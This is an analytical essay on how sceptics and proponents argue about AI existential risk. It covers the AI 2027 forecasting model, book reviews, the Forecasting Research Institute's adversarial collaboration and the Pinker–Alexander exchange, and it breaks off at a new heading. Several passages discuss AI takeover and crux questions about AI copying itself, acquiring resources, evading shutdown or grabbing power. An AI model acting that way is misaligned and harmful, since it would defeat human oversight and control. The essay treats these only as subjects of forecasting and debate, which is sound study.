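In April 2025 a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI automates its own development and may kill everyone by about 2030. Alexander was a co-author. The story became famous partly because it came with forecasting models. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) examined the model, only about 300 lines of code, that forecast when AI would surpass the best human programmers. Its author, a pseudonymous blogger, claims no expertise in AI but works as a computational physicist.

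One of the model's methods starts from an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can usually complete, measured by how long they take a person. The method estimates how long the horizon will take to grow from its present length to the length a superhuman programmer would need. In one version, the horizon doubles at a steady rate. In another, which got a large share of the weight, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

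If the first doubling takes *d* months, then *n* of these accelerating doublings take

$$d\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^{\,n-1}) = 10d\,(1 - 0.9^{\,n}).$$

The total stays below 10*d* for any *n*. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon passes every finite length within 45 months.

If a system can do 15-minute tasks today and a superhuman programmer needs a horizon of one working month, about 167 hours, the horizon has to double 9.4 times. If today's systems were a million times worse, and could manage only tasks that take a person about a thousandth of a second, it would have to double 20 more times.

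| Horizon today | Doublings needed | Steady doubling | Accelerating doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 9.4 | 42 months | 28 months |
| A million times shorter | 29.3 | 132 months | 43 months |

(These are illustrative figures, close to the ones in the model.)

The much worse system needs seven and a half more years with steady doubling, but 15 more months with accelerating doubling. The forecast is meant to rest on a measurement of what AI can do now, but in the accelerating version that measurement hardly affects the answer, because the speed-up begins when the simulation does, whatever the systems can do by then. If doublings get faster because AI is becoming more capable, the speed-up ought to depend on how capable it is.

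Eli Lifland, the author mainly responsible for the model, had read the critique for errors before it came out. He defended acceleration by arguing that an AI that could do everything a person can would have no upper limit on its horizon, so the curve has to go to infinity at some point. He also argued that going from one-year to two-year tasks probably takes fewer new skills than going from one-hour to two-hour tasks. These are reasonable arguments for some acceleration eventually, but they don't justify a fixed 10% starting immediately.

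Lifland also said that the model was the least bad one available, and that publishing it had let people such as titotal criticise it. titotal argued that a model needs either a strong theoretical justification or a good fit to past data before anyone bases decisions on it. *The practical value of flawed models* praised the critique but sided partly with Lifland, because people have to plan for something. The blogger who wrote it had already set the chance of acceleration to about zero when trying out the code. I think titotal has the stronger argument about the model. A simulation makes a rough guess look like a calculation, but people who must plan without a good model can use the guess directly and say that it is one.

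Lifland had released an updated model shortly before the critique appeared. titotal thought it addressed some of the objections but that most still applied. In December 2025 the group replaced it with a new model whose forecast for the full automation of coding was several years later. The group said the forecast moved mostly because it now expected AI to speed up research less along the way, so titotal deserves only part of the credit. The critique had also only undercut a reason to expect superhuman programmers soon, without giving a reason to expect them late.

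Both sides behaved well. titotal said the group was open and helpful, and Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, welcomed the substance of the critique but objected to the word "bad" in its title.

### Reviews of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In their September 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them, and so can't control what goals the systems end up with. They most often compare this to evolution, which selected people for having children but produced people who invented contraception. They add that humanity has only one try, because nobody would survive to learn from a failure.

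Some newspaper reviewers mostly complained about the prose, which gave the authors little to answer. Two critics who knew the subject went further. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, objected to the comparison with evolution because AI developers can, to some extent, look inside their systems, test them in advance and change course when they start to go wrong, none of which was possible with evolution. He also thought the book moved too quickly from the claim that an AI's goals will be imperfect to the claim that it will take over.

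Clara Collier, who edits the magazine *Asterisk*, argued that the claim that there is only one try makes sense only if AI becomes vastly more powerful very suddenly, an assumption the authors had defended in earlier work but hardly argued for in the book. If AI improves gradually, people can learn from each generation how to handle the next.

Max Harms, a colleague of the authors at MIRI, replied that the speed doesn't matter. At some point there will be a first system that could kill everyone if it tried, and whatever keeps it from trying has to work that time, however slowly that point is reached. That is true, but it doesn't fully answer Collier. People are much more likely to get it right if the first dangerous system closely resembles one they have already studied for a year than if it resembles nothing they have seen. So it matters how far lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger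 ones, and researchers can at least begin to study that by checking whether safeguards developed on one model still work on the next.

The authors answered many other objections in a long online supplement to the book. One objection was that an AI would fully understand what its makers wanted. The authors replied that people know evolution selected them to reproduce, and they use contraception anyway. Neither the reviews nor the replies visibly changed the book's main claim, and its title left little room for a small concession.

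### When proponents were the outsiders

For years, machine-learning researchers treated proponents of AI risk arguments much as critics now complain of being treated. In 2009, a panel convened by the main American association for AI research to discuss long-term risks reported general scepticism about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control, though it favoured more research on how to verify what complex systems will do. In 2015, Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison suggests that the worry is premature, but it doesn't identify a faulty premise in the proponents' arguments.

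Karnofsky's impression was that researchers had no particular objection to the risk argument, and he remarked that some avoided the subject for fear of looking unserious. Support from insiders such as Russell helped proponents, as did a change of language. In 2016 Dario Amodei and five co-authors published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which discussed problems such as how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over vases or hiding the mess. Machine-learning researchers could work on these problems without holding any view about extinction, and the field took them up much more readily than it had taken up the risk argument.

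Scholars of AI ethics were harder to persuade because they had already identified harms from AI and felt that nobody was listening. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, its letter cited a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others on the dangers of large language models. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors replied that the letter ignored the harm such systems were already doing to people and focused on imaginary future minds.

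The one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI came two months later. The philosopher Seth Lazar, the machine-learning educator Jeremy Howard and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan published a reply within days. Without claiming that the risk was zero, they argued that technology has mostly been dangerous because of the people who control it. They said the executives who signed the statement were among those best placed to abuse AI, and that rules designed against future rogue systems could strengthen the executives' companies further. They wanted institutions that would deal with present harms and leave society better prepared for new ones, and attention for people who had warned about AI for years without signing any statement.

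This is partly an argument from motive, but a better one than most. Lazar and his co-authors used the signatories' interests to criticise a policy the signatories might shape, not to show that AI can't kill anyone. Interests are directly relevant to that kind of criticism. Their objection is weaker against the signatories who had nothing to sell, including many academics.

Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety had organised the statement, replied that society can manage several risks at once. That is consistent with what Hoes and Gilardi later found in their experiments on public concern. But it is a weak argument about which laws to pass, because a licensing scheme that protects against rogue AI might entrench the largest companies, and a second law about bias wouldn't undo that. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs for a group of governments, has since covered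 bias, privacy and concentrated markets as well as loss of control. That looks like a move towards the critics' position, although a report that many governments commission would probably have been broad anyway.

### Is good criticism scarce, or do proponents ignore it?

Proponents often say they would welcome better critics, and there is some evidence that good criticism is scarce. Karnofsky looked for the strong objections he was sure existed and did not find them. Swoboda and colleagues found hardly any rigorous academic work defending scepticism. People offered prizes partly because they thought they lacked good criticism.

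Critics say that nobody acts on what they write. The two completed contests give this complaint some support, since they drew 476 entries between them and neither sponsor announced a new estimate of the risk from AI. The cases here don't support the complaint that nobody replies. Karnofsky, titotal, Collier, and Cremer and Kemp all got quick replies, some of them long and careful. But these are the famous cases, and critics whose essays got no reply are much harder to find.

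The two complaints may have a common cause. Writing a good criticism takes months of reading, and few people will spend months on an argument they think is silly. Some who do are persuaded, as Karnofsky was, and stop being critics. Others remain unpersuaded and go back to their own work. Because few expert critics remain, the community may conclude that expertise leads to agreement, and those who left may decide that staying would have been pointless. Paying sceptics a salary for several years would probably help more than a prize, which rewards only people who could afford to do the work unpaid first.

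Only two of these cases show a community changing something a critic had specifically complained about, and both are partial. The Singularity Institute improved its management and narrowed its work after Karnofsky's complaints, though it had begun before the critique appeared. *AI 2027* revised and then replaced its model after titotal's critique. In both cases the critic pointed to something definite, such as missing money or the shape of a curve, which the people responsible could check for themselves. Both critics showed their work to those people before publishing it. They don't seem to have needed fame, since titotal writes under a pseudonym.

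Two cases are too few to show which of these features mattered. Both changes were also easy to make, since the institute could hire a bookkeeper and Lifland could rewrite a few hundred lines of code without giving up the belief that AI might kill everyone. Cremer and Kemp asked for a different definition of catastrophe and for different people to decide on it. Even if they had been just as specific, and just as courteous beforehand, their criticism might still have changed nothing.

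## Setting up a structured exchange between sceptics and proponents

Karnofsky and titotal each arranged their own contact with the people they were criticising. An adversarial collaboration includes such contact by design, because people who disagree jointly plan the test or inquiry meant to settle their dispute, often with a neutral arbiter. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the method in the early 2000s as a better way to argue than trading hostile articles.

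No experiment can settle whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe, but a structured exchange can show why people disagree, what evidence would change their minds and what they expect to see in the meantime. The organisers have to choose participants, agree on definitions, have each side state the other's case, look for cruxes, record forecasts and publish whatever remains in dispute. The most thorough attempt so far came about because a much larger one had changed hardly anyone's mind.

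### The persuasion tournament

The larger attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion. They had incentives to be accurate and to persuade each other.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, and a 12% chance of it causing a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median superforecaster gave 0.38% and 2.13%. After four months of discussion, neither group had materially changed the other's views. The two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years, so differences in short-term expectations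 didn't obviously explain the gap.

Readers offered other explanations. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. One participant recalled noticing nobody with much machine learning expertise, and another had seen the discussion dwindle.

FRI responded with a smaller, more intense exchange in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, uses it to test four possible explanations for the disagreement: that the two sides had not engaged enough to understand each other, that they expected different things from AI by 2030, that they expected different things in the longer run, and that they differed about something more basic than AI.

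### Choosing participants

FRI recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament. All had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%, written good explanations and worked well with others. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts in a relevant field. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI, and FRI expected them to put the risk above 10%. It found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which also paid for the project.

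Participants could earn an hourly wage for up to ten hours a week over eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

Choosing people for their patience was sensible. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) questioned 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations, mostly in psychology and economics. One of the scholars' most common pieces of advice was to choose opponents carefully. They also recommended an arbiter whom both sides trust, and junior researchers, who have less invested in the disputed theories. One arbiter analysed the data without knowing which experimental condition was which, so that she couldn't favour anyone. Other arbiters moved quarrelling collaborators into separate email threads.

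FRI chose people because their views were far apart, so the project can show whether two distant camps converge, but not what would happen among researchers with less settled views.

The preparation was also lopsided. FRI asked the sceptics to read a long series of posts by Karnofsky on why this may be the most important century, along with other material recommended by Open Philanthropy staff. It also held three question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts, which most of the sceptics attended. Nobody seems to have given the concerned participants comparable preparation in the sceptics' arguments. This made sense as a response to Alexander's complaint, but it tested whether learning more would change the sceptics' minds much better than it tested whether learning more would change the concerned participants' minds. In a future exchange, each side could set the other a reading list of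 equal length.

### Agreeing on definitions

FRI counted either extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse" as an existential catastrophe. A collapse was unrecoverable if, starting before 2100, the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below 1 million, for at least a million years.

This definition is precise, but it leaves out something many proponents fear. Suppose that AI systems took permanent control of the world in 2060 and kept eight billion people comfortable but powerless. Carlsmith would say that humanity had lost its power, and would probably call this an existential catastrophe. It would not count as a catastrophe under FRI's definition. One concerned participant lowered their forecast during the project because they had shifted some probability from catastrophe to an AI "takeover", though they may have been just as worried as before.

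A broader definition wouldn't necessarily have brought the groups together. FRI also asked for the probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years. The median sceptic said 1% and the median concerned participant said 32%, so the dispute wasn't mainly about whether a few people would survive. But the question didn't cover a loss of control without killing.

Another question, about when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future, came closer to that. The median answers were 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics, but the question is ambiguous. AI might count as the main force in a world where people gladly follow the advice of systems that serve them well, or where people have gradually merged with machines. Two participants could therefore picture the same future and give different dates.

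Definitions matter just as much in short-range questions. One question that turned out to be important was whether AI could "successfully evade being deactivated" outside a controlled environment. That might mean renting servers from several companies, so that a copy survives if one company shuts it down, or it might require breaking into guarded data centres, which is far harder. Before anyone forecasts, the organisers could invent a few borderline cases like these and ask both sides whether each one counts.

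### Stating the other side's case

Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two had to summarise each other's views. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these calls. They also watched an online forum and stepped in a few times when people became combative.

At the end, FRI asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The sceptics argued that extinction by 2100 would require many things to go wrong quickly, that killing everybody is hard, and that theories deserve limited weight without real examples. The concerned participants listed nearly the same points when asked what sceptics thought. The sceptics described the other side's worries equally well, naming fast progress, the difficulty of giving AI the right aims, the pressure on companies to cut corners, and the tendency of systems with very different aims to seek power. They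 also attributed to the concerned side an argument it seldom made itself, that a terrible enough possibility calls for caution even if it is unlikely.

Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against the idea that the groups simply hadn't understood each other. "Moderate" seems right, because someone can list an argument correctly without seeing why anybody finds it compelling, and because the researchers themselves judged how well the lists matched. They could have adapted the test Harry Collins used with gravitational-wave physicists, mixing real sceptics' statements with imitations and asking sceptics to tell them apart.

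Understanding didn't produce agreement:

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error. Six concerned participants lowered theirs and none raised theirs. The sceptics deserve little credit for those reductions. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six said they had become more hopeful because governments and the public were starting to respond.

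Most participants were at least fairly satisfied with their opponents. Seven sceptics were satisfied with the concerned group and one was dissatisfied. Six concerned participants were satisfied with the sceptics and three were not.

Organisers who don't have eight weeks might try a shorter format. In *Anti Debate Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball on AI Policy*, Boeree describes an event at which Kokotajlo and Ball, a policy writer, first had an ordinary debate about whether the government should regulate advanced AI. Each then had to make the best case for the other's view, attack his own arguments and look for solutions both could accept. Boeree calls the format experimental. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, people tended to become more attached to the side they had argued for. If debaters do the same, arguing for the other side as well should help counter this, though nobody seems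 to have measured whether it does.

### Finding cruxes

FRI devoted most of its effort to finding out what would change people's views, which is usually harder for them to say than why they hold those views. Participants and staff suggested about 250 events that might happen by 2030 and shift someone's estimate of the risk. FRI turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts, and chose four questions for about an hour's work each. For every question, participants gave the probability that the event would happen and the risk of existential catastrophe if it did. The researchers then worked out what each person's risk estimate would have to be if it didn't.

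Rosenberg and colleagues give two typical examples of a good crux. In the first, a concerned participant puts the risk at 25% and thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening. The participant's estimate would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. In the second, a sceptic puts the risk at 1% and gives a different event a 20% chance. The sceptic's estimate would rise to 3.37% if that event happened and fall to 0.41% if it didn't.

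In both cases, the two possible later estimates average back to the present one:

$$0.20 \times 6.2\% + 0.80 \times 29.7\% = 25.0\%$$

$$0.20 \times 3.37\% + 0.80 \times 0.41\% \approx 1.0\%$$

You can check someone's claim to have a crux by asking them for their estimate under each possible answer and how likely they think each answer is. The average of those estimates, weighted by likelihood, must equal their current estimate. If they expected the answer to raise their estimate on average, they should have raised it already.

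To compare questions, FRI measured how much of a person's uncertainty each answer should remove. For someone who gives a probability *p*, the uncertainty is

$$H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p),$$

which is zero at 0% and 100% and largest at 50%. With natural logarithms, the concerned participant starts with an uncertainty of 0.562. It would be 0.232 if the event happened and 0.608 if it didn't, so the share the answer should remove is

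$$\frac{0.562 - (0.20 \times 0.232 + 0.80 \times 0.608)}{0.562} \approx 5\%.$$

The same calculation gives about 9% for the sceptic. The two cases represent the median sceptic and the median proponent, each considering only the question that person would learn most from. Knowing for certain whether AI causes a catastrophe would remove 100%, so even the most informative question was worth between a twentieth and a tenth as much.

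Most questions were far less useful. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* contains the project's anonymised forecasts and code. In it, a sceptic called Eve put the risk at 3% whether or not a set of cyberattacks took place, so the attacks are not a crux for her, however alarming they would be.

Some common topics of public debate did just as badly. The median person in each group wouldn't have changed their view if the American economy grew by 4% a year, if the government required companies to test AI before release, or if AI became a partisan issue. Bad wording may explain some of these results. Both groups thought it important whether AI systems would tend to protect themselves and gather resources, but a question about four peer-reviewed demonstrations of this changed hardly anyone's view. One participant thought such demonstrations would be easy to produce.

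The questions that did matter differed between the two groups. Concerned participants mostly wanted to know about progress in making AI safe, and about war between great powers. Sceptics wanted to know whether new technology could kill everyone, and whether an AI would be caught grabbing power or swinging an election.

Of the questions resolving by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people on its own side would change their minds. For concerned participants, it was whether three out of five named safety researchers would halve their estimates of the risk, and for sceptics, whether the median superforecaster's estimate from the tournament would reach 5% or above. This could be tribal, but Rosenberg and colleagues think the likelier explanation is that people you trust may change their minds for good reasons. Still, neither group will change its mind if its members all wait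 for one another to do so first.

### Why the best shared crux closes so little

The question that stood out as a crux for both groups was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off in the wild. FRI paired every sceptic with every concerned participant, making 121 pairs. In 49 of them, some version of this question was expected to reduce the disagreement more than any other question resolving by 2030.

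The effect was still small. FRI's example is the pair in the middle of the ranking, whom it named Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |
| Probability that it finds them | 15% | 31.5% | |

FRI combined their two probabilities for the finding into one of about 22%, using a geometric mean of the odds. The expected gap is then

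$$0.222 \times 30.3 + 0.778 \times 19.2 \approx 21.7,$$

about one point less than the present gap of 22.7. Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.48 points, a reduction of 5.35%. The small difference may come from the logarithmic scale they use to score disagreement.

Blake and Yael move closer together only if METR hasn't found the dangerous abilities by 2030. If METR does find them, the two end up further apart, because Yael becomes much more worried and Blake's view hardly changes.

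The expected change is so small because each person's present estimate is already the average of their two possible later ones. If Blake and Yael agreed on the probability of the finding, the expected gap could not be smaller than the present gap, however much the finding mattered to either of them. It is smaller here only because Yael gives the finding a higher probability than the combined figure, so by that figure her estimate will probably fall.

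An ideal crux would therefore be an event whose meaning both people agree on but whose probability they dispute. Rosenberg and colleagues invent an example. Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and both would say less than 1% if it didn't. Alice gives that growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Once they know the answer, they will agree almost completely. FRI's participants were nothing like this. Even if METR did find the dangerous abilities, the median sceptic would go only to 1%, while the median concerned participant would stay at 25%. (Some concerned participants would even be relieved that somebody had caught the problem in time.)

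For the same reason, some answers should push the groups apart. The median concerned participant gave a 20% chance that the safety researchers would halve their estimates, while the median sceptic gave 3% and wouldn't have changed their view either way. If the sceptics are right that this good news is unlikely, the concerned participants will probably become more worried.

There were other limits. Events by 2030 can provide only so much evidence about the seventy years after that. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% also can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%, because the average of their possible future estimates would then exceed 0.1%. And FRI asked about events one at a time, so several surprises together might close more of the gap than these figures suggest.

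### Longer horizons and different starting points

The groups disagreed less about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. FRI also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that at least one of them would happen, and the median concerned participant gave 40%.

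Much of the dispute therefore seems to be about when things might go wrong. But a sceptic who fears a miserable society in 2700 and a researcher who fears extinction in 2040 can give similar answers to this question while agreeing on little. Many participants also pointed out that nobody has a track record of forecasting a thousand years ahead.

Rosenberg and colleagues trace the rest of the disagreement to different views on how soon AI will far surpass people, how often it will develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. They found more general differences behind these views. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from what happened to other species, including most large mammals, when more intelligent humans arrived. The concerned participants were also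 more willing to trust an argument with several theoretical steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see a real system do something dangerous.

The sceptics took even small risks seriously. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one of them said. Another thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity warranted the same policies as a 25% chance. The organisers could have asked both groups which precautions they would support, and might have found more agreement on that than on probabilities.

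### Recording forecasts and checking them

Most of the crux questions resolve in 2030, and nobody seems to have published a tally of the early results. Counting only the resolved questions in 2026 would unfairly favour the people who expected a lot to happen, because a question about whether something will happen by 2030 can resolve "yes" at any time but "no" only at the deadline.

The METR question doesn't clearly have an answer yet. It requires three specific abilities, including the ability to resist being switched off, and the attack on Hugging Face doesn't by itself establish all three, though it should interest anyone who wanted a real demonstration. Another question was about an enforced international agreement to stop AI development for at least six months. The calls for a slowdown in September 2026 were not such an agreement.

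Some forecasts from the 2022 tournament can now be checked, and both sides did poorly. The median superforecaster expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert in 2030. AI systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary account, mentions a September 2025 follow-up that found both groups had badly underestimated progress. Superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that then occurred.

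One burst of progress can raise scores on several benchmarks at once, so this may be closer to a single mistake than to several independent ones. It is still a mistake about AI by people whose main qualification was their accuracy on short-range questions. The experts' forecasts for the Mathematical Olympiad were closer, but that doesn't show that they are right about extinction.

The pace of AI progress is relevant to the sceptics' estimates, though. They gave bad outcomes a 30% chance over a thousand years but existential catastrophe only about a 0.1% chance by 2100, partly because they expected AI to take centuries to become the dominant force. If AI is arriving faster than they thought, some of the danger they foresaw for later centuries should move into this one. A sceptic who has been surprised by the pace should probably raise their estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100, but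 not necessarily by much, because their other reasons, such as the difficulty of killing everybody, are unaffected.

An exchange should include some questions that resolve within a year, so that participants can find out how they did while they still remember why they gave their answers.

### Publishing what remains in dispute

Scholars in other fields don't often concede to their opponents either. Isch and colleagues asked respondents whether the collaboration had changed anyone's beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and about 41% gave an answer too complicated to classify. Nobody said the results had favoured the other side more than their own, and five complained that their opponent hadn't changed their views enough.

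These figures probably overstate how well the method works. Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people, and all 29 who answered came from projects that were published or close to it, so abandoned collaborations weren't represented. The respondents were also describing their own open-mindedness from memory. FRI's project did better if any changed forecast counts, since 15 of its 22 participants changed theirs, but a change from 0.10% to 0.12% is small.

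Still, 27 of the 29 said they would do it again, nine of them only under the right conditions. Many had learned when each side's prediction held, which was more useful than learning who was right. One respondent was glad that everyone had to agree beforehand on what a good study looked like, instead of arguing afterwards about data that only one side had collected. Some recommended written agreements, almost like contracts, and one team had promised in advance to publish the results whichever theory they supported.

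A joint statement is a much easier way to publish the result of an exchange. In November 2025 several *AI 2027* authors published one with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will spread through society gradually, as electricity did. The two groups are about as far apart as informed people get on how soon AI will transform the world. They agreed that nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably pursue its intended aims, that companies should be more transparent, and that governments need more capacity to follow what the industry is doing.

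They also agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until it can do nearly everything people can, and that such a system would not be a normal technology if it arrived and came into use soon. So they agree on what that would mean but disagree about how likely it is in the near future. Their position is close to that of Alice and Bob, and their disagreement is a better crux than most of those FRI's participants found. The statement's weakness is that its authors chose which points to include, and people can sign a sentence about transparency while wanting quite different laws.

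It may also be possible to map a dispute without bringing anyone together. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract arguments about AI from 493 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*. Two models did each task separately and a third merged their results. The models labelled every premise as a definition, a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim or a value judgment. They then compared 9,182 pairs of arguments about existential risk, each matching one speaker's optimistic argument with another speaker's pessimistic one. In each pair they looked for "root" disagreements, which wouldn't disappear if the speakers settled some other point.

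| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgment | 16.6% | 11.1% |

(Definitions make up the rest.)

Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both treat extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether well-behaved AI systems could contain the damage when others fail. Values seemed to matter more in arguments about AI companions, where one guest pointed to reduced loneliness and another simply thought human company was better. The analysis included few arguments about companions, so the difference could be due to chance.

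The guests of one technology podcast aren't a fair sample of the debate. Critics such as Cremer and Kemp, whose objection is about who gets to define a catastrophe, may hardly appear among them, and including more such critics could raise the share of disagreements that are about values. About three quarters of the conclusions also depended on at least one unspoken premise, which the models had to guess, and human coders checked the results for only thirty speakers.

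Koçak and colleagues rightly note that FRI's months of discussion also pointed to causal beliefs and forecasts rather than moral conflict. But FRI's participants also differed over how far to trust a long theoretical argument, and none of the five labels covers a disagreement about what counts as good evidence. The models would probably label it a dispute about a forecast or a cause. That would make it look easier to settle than it is, because two people who differ in this way can disagree about whether the same new study should change their minds.

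## How to judge a public exchange, using Pinker and Alexander in 2026

Most arguments about AI risk have no organiser to settle definitions or record forecasts, so readers have to do that work themselves. Five questions help, provided the reader puts them to both sides:

1. Does the writer address the other side's best case?
2. Does he answer the point the other person made, or only one close to it?
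3. Has he made predictions that anyone can check, and how did they turn out?
4. What does he concede?
5. Does he argue from his opponent's character or motives?

The public exchange in the autumn of 2026 between the blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and the psychologist Steven Pinker gives readers plenty of material for practising how to judge such arguments.

### A challenge and two letters

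On 20 September Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had called people like him paranoid and preposterous often enough, and challenged Pinker to a public debate. Shapira gives the stakes as $5,000 against $1,000 in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*.

Pinker declined to debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) called such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool" and said they reduce a complicated issue to two sides and reward clever put-downs. He had taken part in only one, which Malcolm Gladwell opened by calling his hair effeminate. He also asked whether bets shouldn't be about verifiable predictions rather than which speaker an audience prefers.

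Pinker was right about audience votes. The two votes at the Munk debate on AI couldn't even show how many people had changed their minds. He also answered Alexander in writing twice, so declining to go on stage didn't mean he was avoiding criticism.

In his reply on 6 October, Alexander agreed that debates are bad for finding the truth, but said he had proposed one because he thought Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable". He promised to answer the arguments first and impugn Pinker's honour afterwards, which at least lets a reader judge the two separately.

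### Is intelligence one quantity?

Alexander takes four of Pinker's arguments in order. The first is about intelligence. Pinker complains that people who fear AI treat intelligence as an amount of power, on a scale that runs from animals to dull humans, smart humans, AI, and finally a superintelligence that knows everything. In his view, an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting.

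Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but says nobody has a good argument that it will do so just below human level. He also argues that mental abilities tend to go together. People who do well on one kind of mental test usually do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. Researchers have found something similar in rats and primates. For AI models, he cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in test scores.

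This is good evidence that one number can usefully summarise how capable a model is, but weaker evidence of a single underlying ability. If you measured the height, vocabulary and shoe size of children aged four to fourteen, one factor would explain most of the variation because all three increase with age, even though foot size doesn't affect vocabulary. Similarly, newer AI models have had more data and computing power, so their scores on almost everything have risen together.

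In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*, Hanania suggests that people who had seen many poor objections to *g* may have become too ready to place animals and machines on the same scale. That might explain why someone believes in a single scale, but it doesn't show that the belief is false.

As Alexander says, his argument requires only that the process that made GPT-6 better than GPT-2 at nearly everything keep working for a few more generations. It doesn't require intelligence to be a single ability.

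He also brings up a joke paper from 2017, which "proved" that machines can never be larger than humans because size has many dimensions. A snake is long but not tall. A cruise ship is still bigger than a person, so the joke works well against anyone who says that "more intelligent than humans" means nothing. But Pinker also says a system has to learn by experiment, and neither the joke nor *g* is relevant to that point. An AI could be smarter than every living chemist and still have to wait three weeks for a reaction to finish. This matters for the risk because people would have much more time to notice a takeover that needed years of laboratory work.

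### Pinker's forecasts

Alexander says Pinker has underestimated AI at every stage since 2019. In 2022 the two joined a long email discussion about whether language models would keep improving as companies made them larger. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who also took part, introduced some of it in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*. He recalled that Pinker was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while Aaronson and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities.

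| Year | Pinker's view, mostly as Alexander reports it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | AI was unlikely to become much more intelligent than it was around the time of GPT-2 | Every later generation was clearly better |
| 2022 | Larger models would probably go on making GPT-3's kind of mistake | GPT-4 could add one trophy to two, which GPT-3 couldn't |
| 2023 | Models couldn't tell that someone alive in the morning and evening was alive in the afternoon, and "I doubt it will improve exponentially" | Later models learned to do far harder things |

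An opponent chose these examples, so a careful reader would look up the originals, which may read as doubts rather than predictions. The last example is also hard to judge because of the word "exponentially". The length of the tasks that AI can complete has grown roughly exponentially, but a score out of 100 can't do that for long. Alexander also states as fact that an unreleased OpenAI model has solved Navier–Stokes, a famous problem about the flow of fluids. This was OpenAI's own claim, but his case doesn't depend on it.

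Pinker has conceded the main point. He admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become and didn't foresee how recklessly companies would release them, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese summary of an article in The Decoder.

### Would a capable system want power?

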